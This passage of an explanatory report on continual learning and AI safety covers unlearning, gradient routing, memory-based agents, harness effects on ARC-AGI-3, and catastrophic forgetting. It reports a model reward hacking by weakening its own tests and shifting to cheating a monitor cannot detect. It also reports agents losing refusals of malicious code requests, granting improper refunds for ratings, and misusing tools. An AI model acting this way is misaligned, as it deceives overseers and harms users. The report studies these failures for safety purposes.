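Filtering was much less effective when the missing text was supplied in the model's context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them both closed-book, where the model had only its own knowledge, and open-book, where its context included the relevant summary. In the open-book version, filtered models performed well, much as the unfiltered ones did.

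Circuit breaking helped here, because it interferes with the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both protections resisted the open-book questions and most of the fine-tuning. None of the models withstood an attack combining fine-tuning with open-book questions.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had predicted something like this a year earlier. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, were writing about unlearning, the family of methods that try to delete knowledge from a finished model. They argued that even perfect deletion would leave a way back. Call the original model *M* and the model after deletion M̂. Let X̂ stand for the forbidden material. Their claim is that someone can find a prompt for which

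M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

so that the cleaned model, given the right introduction, behaves as though it had never forgotten.

In their example, a model understands ears, eyes, tails, bigness, stripes and galloping. A cat is an animal with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. Suppose a developer deletes every trace of tigers. The model still knows about cats, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to recognize zebras, so a user can reteach it what a tiger is in one sentence, by describing a big, striped cat. The developer could prevent this by deleting stripes too, but then the model could no longer recognize zebras.

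The paper contains no experiments, and its argument applies only to ideas that someone can work out from what remains. Byrnes's linear algebra example covers the opposite case, where a subject has so many layers that a definition in the context may not help much. The open-book result doesn't settle which case is more common, because O'Brien and colleagues designed their questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them using the summary. The models showed that they could find a fact in a paragraph, which is much easier than mastering a science they had never studied.

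Even the easy case matters for an agent with a web browser, because the agent can look up facts its developers left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can search for dangerous text gains little from having a model read it to them. This is less reassuring about an agent that acts on what it reads than about a chatbot that only answers questions.

Learning after release would weaken the protection further. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a blog post on learning agents, points out that a model can take in only a limited amount of missing material in one session, while an agent that keeps learning could accumulate it. Today a company can inspect a whole dataset before it lets a customer fine-tune a model. Someone could feed a learning agent the same material one piece at a time, which would be much harder to notice. If the agent stores what it learns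 as text, a filter could at least check that text.

### Confining a lesson to part of the network

Another approach lets the model learn the unwanted material but tries to confine it to one part of the network, which the developer can then delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. In ordinary training, the algorithm calculates for each weight a gradient, a number showing which way and how strongly to adjust that weight, and every example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes so that examples of a chosen kind affect only the chosen part of the network.

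Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried an improved version on a model with 254 million weights, which they trained on English Wikipedia. Their aim was to remove biology. They reserved a small part of each layer for it, consisting of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. Training then went as follows:

1. When an article carried the label "biology", the model processed it with the whole network. The algorithm calculated all the gradients as usual, then set those outside the reserved part to zero. Only the reserved weights changed.
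2. For a random tenth of the remaining articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off. The rest of the network had to predict the text without it and so learned to manage alone.
3. The other nine tenths went through ordinary training, with every weight free to change.
4. At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

Once the reserved part has begun to specialize, biology in unlabelled text also tends to change the reserved weights most. This matters for the third step because articles on medicine or farming contain plenty of biology. The researchers measured the effect in a separate experiment on removing Spanish from a small bilingual model. They left about 144 million tokens of Spanish text unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the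 unlabelled amount.

The biology deletion was relatively hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned several models on biology and counted the steps each needed to match a model that had never lost the subject. A model treated with a leading unlearning method needed 50 steps. The routed model needed 350, the same as a model trained without any biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles.

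Routing made the model slightly worse at general subjects, about as much as cutting its training by 5% or 6% would have. The model also did somewhat worse in medicine, chemistry and environmental science, though the drop was smaller than for the model whose filter had removed those subjects altogether. The researchers expect that anyone could still supply the missing biology in the context.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the method by giving each of several subjects its own removable module. Their main test used a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After one training run, they could remove any combination of the modules, whereas filtering would have needed a new run for each combination.

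The researchers scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance, so a score of 1 means as good as the ordinary model. When every document was correctly labelled, the modular model performed much like a filtered model on both the kept and the deleted subjects. When the researchers removed half of the labels, filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, because the unlabelled documents stayed in their training data, while the modular model scored 0.60. Scores on deleted subjects remain this high partly because much of the skill in predicting a virology paper, for example, is skill in predicting English, which no one wants to delete. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap in performance between kept and deleted subjects grew with size.

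Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap heavily. A general agent has many such abilities. For example, CodeBot needs to recognize a security flaw to repair it, and the same knowledge would help it exploit one. Nobody has yet shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant or an agent.

Ward and colleagues applied routing to behaviour. They gave their model an arithmetic puzzle to solve with a short program. The model wrote both the program and its test, and earned a reward if the program passed, so it could succeed by weakening the test. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend. An automatic monitor could detect one form of cheating but not the others.

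When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped doing it but cheated in a different way in about 26% of its attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved. The researchers then tried routing, which left the rewards unchanged but let attempts flagged by the monitor change only a removable set of added weights. They also trained the part of the model they meant to keep on programming problems that offered no chance to cheat.

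By the end of training, the complete model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers removed the extra weights, it almost never cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't detect. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers added and removed the same weights without routing, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the near-absence of cheating depended on the routing.

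They compared routing with two other ways to prevent the cheating. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that invites the bad behaviour, then removes the instruction afterwards in the hope that the behaviour will stop too. Preventative steering instead pushes the model's internal activity towards the bad behaviour during training, then stops pushing afterwards. Both methods reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it. In a variant where only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as routing.

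This is the best evidence so far that developers can confine a tendency, not just a body of facts. It comes from a single kind of puzzle, some much smaller toy tasks and a trial in which a larger model imitated recorded examples of coding work. The method also needs a monitor that catches at least some of the bad behaviour, because developers can't route a lesson if they don't know it is spreading.

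### Lessons that nobody prepared

Researchers wrote or selected nearly all of the data in these experiments to produce an effect. The filtering and routing studies also used small models. Shilov and colleagues describe theirs as orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train theirs to hold a conversation or work as agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the evidence on how narrow lessons spread comes from deliberate, one-off training. An agent that learns from its own work would take in lessons gradually, from an unlabelled mix of good and bad examples.

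Wang and colleagues ran two tests that come closer to ordinary experience. In one, they fine-tuned models on text that people had written naturally. The models became broadly misaligned only if the training also made them slightly incoherent or if the original model was already slightly misaligned. In the other, they studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models didn't become broadly malicious, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The effects of ordinary experience may therefore spread less dramatically than those of training on 6,000 pieces of terrible advice, and in ways that are harder to detect.

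The harm would depend on what the agent's work rewards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares a learning agent to employees whose jobs slowly change them. People paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, and people who negotiate for a living often get better at manipulating others. A company that trains a model before release can look for such incentives and remove them. It has much less control over the incentives at each customer's office, where an agent that kept learning might get most of its training.

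## Experiments with agents that adapt while their weights stay fixed

The player in the gambling problem used a fixed rule and a running count to learn which arm was better. Researchers have built much larger agents the same way, with a neural network in place of the rule and a store of past events in place of the count. Some of these agents improve a great deal without any change to their weights. Others pick up bad advice from their own notes, or stop refusing requests they used to refuse.

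### An agent trained to learn within a task

An early large example is AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. AdA plays in XLand, a simulated 3D world that it sees in first person. Each task has a goal, a landscape, some objects and rules for what happens when the objects meet. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The designers can hide some of the rules, so AdA has to discover them by trying things out. XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

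During training, AdA attempted each task between one and six times in a row, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. The world returned to its starting state after every trial, but AdA kept its memory until a new task began, so it could use in later trials what it had found out in earlier ones. An automatic curriculum favoured tasks that AdA was close to mastering, since AdA would learn little from tasks that were far too easy or too hard. The team then froze AdA's weights and tested it on tasks it had never seen.

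On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, extra trials raised AdA's score in over 80% of cases. The team also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and human players. AdA improved from trial to trial about as steeply as the humans did, though the humans complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. In one of these tasks, combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end. AdA used its early trials to test combinations and, once it had found the right one, used later trials to collect the objects more efficiently. After eight trials on this task, AdA relied only on its memory and did nearly as well as a copy that the team had fine-tuned on the test tasks.

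The kind of memory made a large difference. A plain recurrent network, which compresses all its past inputs into one running summary, failed to adapt in XLand. AdA uses a version of the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so it can use information from particular earlier moments. Lengthening the memory improved scores further, most of all on the tasks that were hardest for AdA.

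AdA comes close to the design in which a whole task counts as one query and the agent forgets everything when the task ends. By the third trial, though, AdA's actions depend on what happened in the first two, and some of them would be hard to predict from its training. The team trained a second version partly on two-player tasks in which both players shared a goal. Given a few trials on an unfamiliar task, two copies of this agent learned to split the work, although the team had rewarded only success at the task.

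### Fewer lessons made it a worse learner

The DeepMind team also varied the range of training tasks. One group of agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks, combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. Another trained on 200 million tasks, from 4,000 landscapes and 50,000 games. Among networks of the same size, those trained on the larger pool scored higher on unseen tasks. The gap was especially clear at the lower end of the scores, and wider for the larger of the two networks tested. The team suggests that large networks are prone to overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of the training tasks at the expense of what carries over to new ones.

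The team also compared two pools of equal size, one with more complex tasks than the other, and found that simpler tasks could limit the benefit of a bigger network.

Narrow training limited how well AdA could learn afterwards, as well as what it knew. This is a problem for the plan to teach an agent a few subjects and freeze it, because such an agent would often meet unfamiliar work and would be badly prepared to adapt to it. The weakness can be specific to one kind of situation. AdA couldn't solve a hand-made task, solvable by humans, in which the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand.

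A pool of 200 million tasks is still broad, so the experiment shows that adaptation gets worse as the range of tasks shrinks, but not what happens when a developer teaches only a handful of subjects. The team trained one agent for each setting in these comparisons, having seen little variation between repeated runs. AdA also learned only from XLand. A language model already trained on much of the internet might keep most of its ability to adapt after narrow fine-tuning, but the AdA experiments didn't test this.

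### Lessons kept as text

AdA forgot each task as soon as the next one began. *Learning on the Job* tested agents that keep their lessons in a memory system called Spark. The agent attempted 97 customer service tasks for a bank. In each, it talked to a simulated customer and had to make the right changes in the bank's database, and it could search roughly 700 policy documents for the relevant rules. It attempted each task four times, in separate conversations, and went through all 97 once before repeating any.

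After each conversation, the model reviewed it and wrote one rule in the form "WHEN this situation arises, THEN do this". It filed the rule under a question that a future agent might ask during a similar conversation. Later agents had to search for the rules themselves, because the harness never supplied them. The model could save rules only after the customer had left, to guard against storing mistakes it was confident about.

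The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. In the weaker kind, the model received only a report of whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. In the stronger kind, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. In a separate experiment, each model could read the rules that the other had written from corrections, but couldn't add its own. The table gives the share of successful conversations, averaged over the four rounds.

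| Model | No memory | Told only pass or fail | Given corrections | Reading the other model's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Without memory, both models' scores stayed flat.

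When the models exchanged rules, Mistral Large did much better with Sonnet's rules than with its own. It finished slightly ahead of Sonnet when Sonnet had no memory, though that margin is too small to rely on. Sonnet also improved with Mistral Large's rules, although Mistral Large succeeded about a quarter as often as Sonnet. Much of the skill in these tasks was evidently in the text of the rules, which a model with different weights could use.

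The agents may have just been looking up answers. A correction contains the solution to a task that the agent will soon meet again, so an improvement between the first round and the fourth needn't involve much learning. The researchers reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, that the rules describe situations instead of particular cases, and that a second model could apply them. But one of their own results supports the objection. First-round scores were no better than without memory, even though the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks by the time the last ones came up. The researchers attribute this to the test, in which most tasks depend on a rule that no other task uses.

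The study is decent evidence that an agent with fixed weights can get better at recurring tasks. It didn't test new types of task. The researchers work for the company that makes Spark, they ran each condition only once, and their feedback was always correct, unlike customers' feedback.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of learning by playing. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and the agent has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, the foundation that created it, found that people could solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each level it is

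(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 therefore earns 1% for the level. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A revision of ARC Prize's paper in April put the best score at 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

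Astra's advantage over earlier models can't explain the difference between its own two scores. The dispute over harnesses had begun in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history of a game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a list of its moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

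OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model needed about a sixth as many output tokens.

In a test that ARC Prize ran with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the skill had come from the people who built the harness, which is why ARC Prize had kept its own harness plain. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported a reply to OpenAI from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. For the same reason, he rejected harnesses made for the benchmark, but he accepted general settings open to all of a company's API users, provided that everyone reported the settings and the cost.

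ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
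|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses within each row. The gap between them is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, as many reports did, because Sol used the Standard harness.

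If OpenAI served the same weights in both cases, as ARC Prize assumes, then the weights alone didn't determine how well Astra could learn a game. The information the harness preserved between moves mattered at least as much. But the gap doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the adapter also differs from the Standard harness in other ways. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so part of Astra's trouble in the Standard harness may have come from working in an unfamiliar way. Strands Agents reported another large jump, from 30.16% to 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, but it makes the harness that produced that result, so ARC Prize's own measurements are better evidence.

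Astra also changed its surroundings as it played. It invented a shorthand for its notes, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

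A reviewer could read those notes and programs. But the configuration that learned best in this case used the adapter, which preserves an opaque reasoning state that ARC Prize and other outsiders can't inspect.

ARC Prize acknowledges that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and clear goals. Adaptation in these tests also lasts only as long as a game, so the tests are closer to AdA's trials than to months of office work.

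### Notes that make an agent worse

Agents that keep notes for longer have to rely on what they wrote earlier. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measured how often such notes are unreliable. They took four existing systems that turn an agent's experience into reusable text and ran them on three series of tasks with the same fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then stopped each system partway through a series, split its memory into single claims and tested each one separately on later tasks.

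Let *A* be the whole memory and *a* one claim in it. The value of the claim is the average of

score with *A* − score with *A* minus *a*

over the later tasks on which the system would have shown *a* to the agent. Huang and Ma repeated each comparison five times. They called a claim harmful only if the 95% confidence interval for its value lay entirely below zero, which should happen by chance for roughly one useless but harmless claim in forty.

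The harmful share was far higher than that. It ranged from 11.7% to 13.4%, depending on the tasks, for Mem0, a general memory system, and from 26.0% to 32.7% for Trace2Skill, which distils experience into written skills. The other two systems fell in between. The systems that drew general lessons from experience did worse than the one that mainly stored facts, perhaps because a general lesson can be wrong in more ways.

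Some of the harmful claims depended on information that the agent wouldn't have the next time. Others didn't suit the later tasks or had gone out of date. In one series of tasks, the database was reorganized halfway through, which can make a correct note wrong. CodeBot could easily go wrong in the same way if it still had a note to use pnpm after the team had switched to another package manager.

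Huang and Ma's remedy is to withhold general claims from the agent until enough later observations support them. If an agent inspects a database and sees that order amounts are in a certain column, it can use that claim immediately because it was checked directly against the database. If the agent concludes from a single task that pending orders never count as revenue, the claim is withheld. Each later observation that agrees with the claim adds one to a count, and each contradiction subtracts one. The agent sees the claim once the count reaches three and stops seeing it if the count falls below three again. A claim that stays below its threshold for three consecutive batches of tasks is deleted.

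Over six series of tasks, the full system had the highest overall score with each of the four models Huang and Ma tried. Letting every claim in immediately lowered the scores on all three series where they tested that change.

Memory still helped with some kinds of work and hurt with others. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Mem0 produced the largest improvement of any system on the database tasks and the largest loss on poker, where the model did much better without memory. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, every system lowered the poker score, including the new one. Every system raised the average score over the six series, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed these losses.

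### Refusals lost without a change in the weights

In Huang and Ma's study, a harmful note makes the agent lose some points. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents behave less safely after improving themselves through their weights, memory, tools or workflow. The experiments on memory, tools and workflow leave the weights unchanged.

In the first memory experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of real software bugs three times and summarized the strategies it had found useful. Nobody tried to corrupt the agent during this work. The researchers then gave it requests for malicious code. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of these requests and carried out 0.6%. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%.

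This is the most direct evidence against the idea that fixed weights mean fixed behaviour. But the experiment only compared having strategies with having none, so we don't know whether something in these particular lessons reduced the refusals or whether any advice on how to get code written would have done the same.

A second set of experiments tested whether agents would repeat whatever had earned praise before. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a record of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In one case, the feedback favoured reassurance and breathing exercises. The next user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The seven models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave responses that worked against the user or the business 71.8%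 of the time on average. Without the records, no model gave an unsafe response.

The researchers had written those records to create temptation, so 71.8% is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. They also ran a simulation in which the memories built up naturally. A customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and answered ten test questions after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. The logs showed that shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

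Agents also behaved unsafely after changes to their tools. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and then reuse it for a riskier one, such as unpacking an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, the eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In some cases the tool was flawed, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the most cautious of six models rejected only 7.28% of them.

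The workflow experiment changed only the scaffold, the program that calls the model. An automatic search ran for 20 rounds, looking for the scaffold that solved the most programming exercises. The winning scaffold had the model answer three times independently and then choose the best answer. With it, the system refused only 5.6% of malicious requests, down from 36.3%. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, and more detailed answers to malware requests were often more dangerous.

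Instructions partly restored the agents' refusals. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below their original level. An instruction to look for dangers worked much better against the malicious software projects, where it raised one model's refusals from 7.28% to 69.0%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But the problem doesn't depend on a weak model, because a model that learns well from its context will learn from whatever is there, including a record of customers who rewarded the wrong behavior.

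### What fixed weights hold constant

Pacchiardi and colleagues' scheme allows an agent's behaviour to change with its memory even while its weights are fixed. The coding agent changed in this way when its stored strategies cut refusals by 45 percentage points, with the same weights and the same requests. The second claim behind the proposal, that fixing the weights fixes the behaviour, is therefore false for an agent that keeps notes, writes its own tools or revises its own workflow.

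The way the agent responds to its experience does stay constant, including what it fails to learn from that experience. More trials made AdA better at most tasks, but it still didn't learn to use one object to move another. Notes can supply a fact or procedure that the agent is able to use, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they can supply every ability its training left out.

Fixed weights also let the developer undo an agent's adaptation by deleting its memory. The same model that powered the coding agent refused 99.4% of malicious requests without the agent's strategies, so deleting them would restore that behavior. Huang and Ma could find the harmful claims only because text can be split into pieces to remove and test separately. Harmful content is harder to find when people can't read the memory, as with Astra's adapter. Deleting the memory also doesn't recover refunds already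 paid or remove bad rules that other agents have copied.

A reset also erases what the agent has learned. If a bank cleared Claude Sonnet 5's learned rules before every conversation, it would always be using the agent it had tested. But on the tasks in *Learning on the Job*, the agent succeeded 24.8% of the time without its learned rules, compared with 39.7% when it kept them.

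## Experiments that change the weights after training

An agent that keeps its lessons in notes has to find the right note at the right moment. If further training put the lessons into its weights, the agent would have them in every task without looking them up. The main difficulty is that training on new lessons tends to damage what the agent learned from earlier ones.

### How one lesson overwrites another

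Suppose a tiny model estimates delivery times on two routes. It has one weight for route A, *a*, one for route B, *b*, and a third, *w*, that both routes share. Its estimates are

route A: w + a
route B: w + b

All three weights start at zero. Training measures the error as the square of the difference between the estimate and the true time. Each training step moves a weight against its gradient, the rate at which the error grows as the weight increases:

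new weight = old weight − 0.25 × gradient

Route A takes 20 minutes, but the model's estimate is 0. The gradient for both *w* and *a* is therefore 2 × (0 − 20) = −40, and both weights rise by 10. The estimate is now 10 + 10 = 20.

The developer then trains the model only on route B, which takes 40 minutes. The model's estimate is 10 + 0 = 10, so the gradient for *w* and *b* is 2 × (10 − 40) = −60, and both rise by 15. The new estimate for route B is 25 + 15 = 40, which is correct. But the estimate for route A is now 25 + 10 = 35, although route A still takes 20 minutes and *a* hasn't changed.

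The model could have got both routes right with *w* = 10, *a* = 10 and *b* = 30. Training did not reach that solution because the second step did not use the error on route A. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a new task puts "no pressure to preserve old-task loss" on the weights. Many of a language model's billions of weights are used for several tasks, as *w* is here.

Fixing *w* before the second lesson would have protected route A, but a model with too many fixed weights can't learn anything new. Researchers have called this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma since the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s.

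According to IBM, most remedies for forgetting belong to one of three families. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, so the developer would keep training on route A as well. The more a model has learned, the more old material this training has to cover. Regularization limits how far the important weights can move. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, does this by slowing changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. Dynamic architectures add new weights for new skills. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to do this, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would be a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

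### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart, then another two, and so on for thousands of tasks. They scored the network only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not lower its score. Its accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about what a simple linear model achieves.

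Part of the trouble was that more and more of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, leaving fewer for training to adjust. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random weights to a small fraction of the least-used units, and networks trained this way kept learning.

This remedy could conflict with efforts to prevent forgetting, because a unit that rarely does anything might be needed for a rare but important job, such as refusing an unusual request. It's also unclear how soon a large pretrained model would start to lose its ability to learn, since Dohare and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, found that large pretrained models kept learning well from one task to the next.

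### Fast weights and slow weights

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a patient who, like Drexler's imaginary expert, can't form new memories. The model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones, adapts instantly but keeps nothing once the text has left the context. The feedforward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training, don't change after release.

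The Hope model has a chain of feedforward blocks that update their weights at different rates. Fast blocks update after each short stretch of text, and slower blocks update after longer stretches. The fast blocks learn new material quickly but soon forget it. Slower blocks change less and remember longer, so the model can sometimes recover part of what a fast block has forgotten from a slower one. The full version of Hope also replaces attention with a memory that learns how to update itself.

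The largest Hope model the team trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for a standard Transformer of the same size. The team also added the multi-speed blocks to existing Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights.

In a test for forgetting, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. A model using only ordinary in-context learning could handle either language alone, but its scores collapsed when it had to learn one after the other. Each extra level of memory improved the scores. With three extra levels, the model did almost as well on the two languages in sequence as the ordinary model did on each separately.

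Hope was much worse than a Transformer at recalling exact details. In one test, the researchers hid several labelled items in a text of 16,000 tokens and asked for one of them. The Transformer found it 61.4% of the time and Hope 14.8%. Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting "is not 'solved' in general" and regard it as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to store more.

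Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was less impressed. He told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less", and that people still had to prepare the training data carefully. He also warned that a model with several learning systems running at once could be hard to control, because it might be unclear which one had made a mistake.

### Changing only a few weights

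In the delivery example, updating *b* alone would have done no harm. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) looked for a similarly harmless update in a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced one of its 22 feedforward blocks with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model runs four parallel searches of the memory, each retrieving only a few dozen slots.

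Updating every slot that the model used still caused catastrophic forgetting, because some slots help with general jobs such as grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

share of the current lookups × log[(B + 1) / (n + 1)]

Here *B* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000 in this experiment), and *n* is the number of those batches in which the model used the slot. If the model used a slot in all 1,000, the second part of the score is log 1 = 0, so the slot ranks at the bottom. If it used the slot in only ten, the second part is about 4.5. The method updates the highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

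The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested it on a different set of factual questions. Its score on these questions dropped by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with the sparse method, which updated at most 500 slots per step. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added similar memory layers to models that had already finished training, and again found little forgetting. Full fine-tuning severely damaged the same models' performance on school maths problems.

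These are large improvements, but the new lessons were mostly facts. A fact may need only a few slots, whereas a tendency to be careful with other people's files probably depends on much more of the network. The sample of ordinary text determines which slots the method protects. To protect a model's refusals, a developer would presumably have to include in that sample requests the model should refuse.

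### Learning from the model's own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate an expert's answers word for word. If the expert writes very differently from the model, the training has to change a lot. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, have the model learn from answers that it writes itself:

1. The "student" is the model with only a question in front of it. It writes an answer.
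2. The "teacher" is a slightly smoothed version of the same model, which also sees an expert's answer to the question.
3. For each token in the student's answer, the training algorithm compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the possible tokens.
4. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If *x* is the question, *c* the expert's answer and π the model, the aim is to reduce

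D( π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In practice, the researchers got the best results by measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from teacher to student.

The method depends on in-context learning, since the teacher is better than the student only if it can use the expert's answer. The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 chose the right software tool in 42% of cases without an example and in 100% with one. A 3-billion-weight version learned too little from examples, and ordinary fine-tuning worked better for it.

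The researchers trained the 7-billion-weight model on three skills separately. They also measured its average score on six older tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. That average was 65.5 before training.

| Training | New skill, before → after | Older tests, after |
|---|---|---|
| Science, ordinary fine-tuning | 32.1 → 66.2 | 53.4 |
| Science, self-distillation | 32.1 → 70.2 | 64.5 |
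| Tool use, ordinary fine-tuning | 42.9 → 63.2 | 56.0 |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 42.9 → 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine, ordinary fine-tuning | 30.1 → 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Medicine, self-distillation | 30.1 → 40.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation also worked when the model learned the three skills one after another. But after the science training, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, even with self-distillation. This loss would matter to an agent, and it is not visible in the averages. Self-distillation also took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the student sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text...", although it had been given no text.

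In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to teach the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training ended. The model then answered 89% of the questions with every detail correct. The original model got 91% when the researchers put the right article in its context, so the weights may not have needed to change. This comparison favors the original model, because a real search would sometimes return the wrong article.

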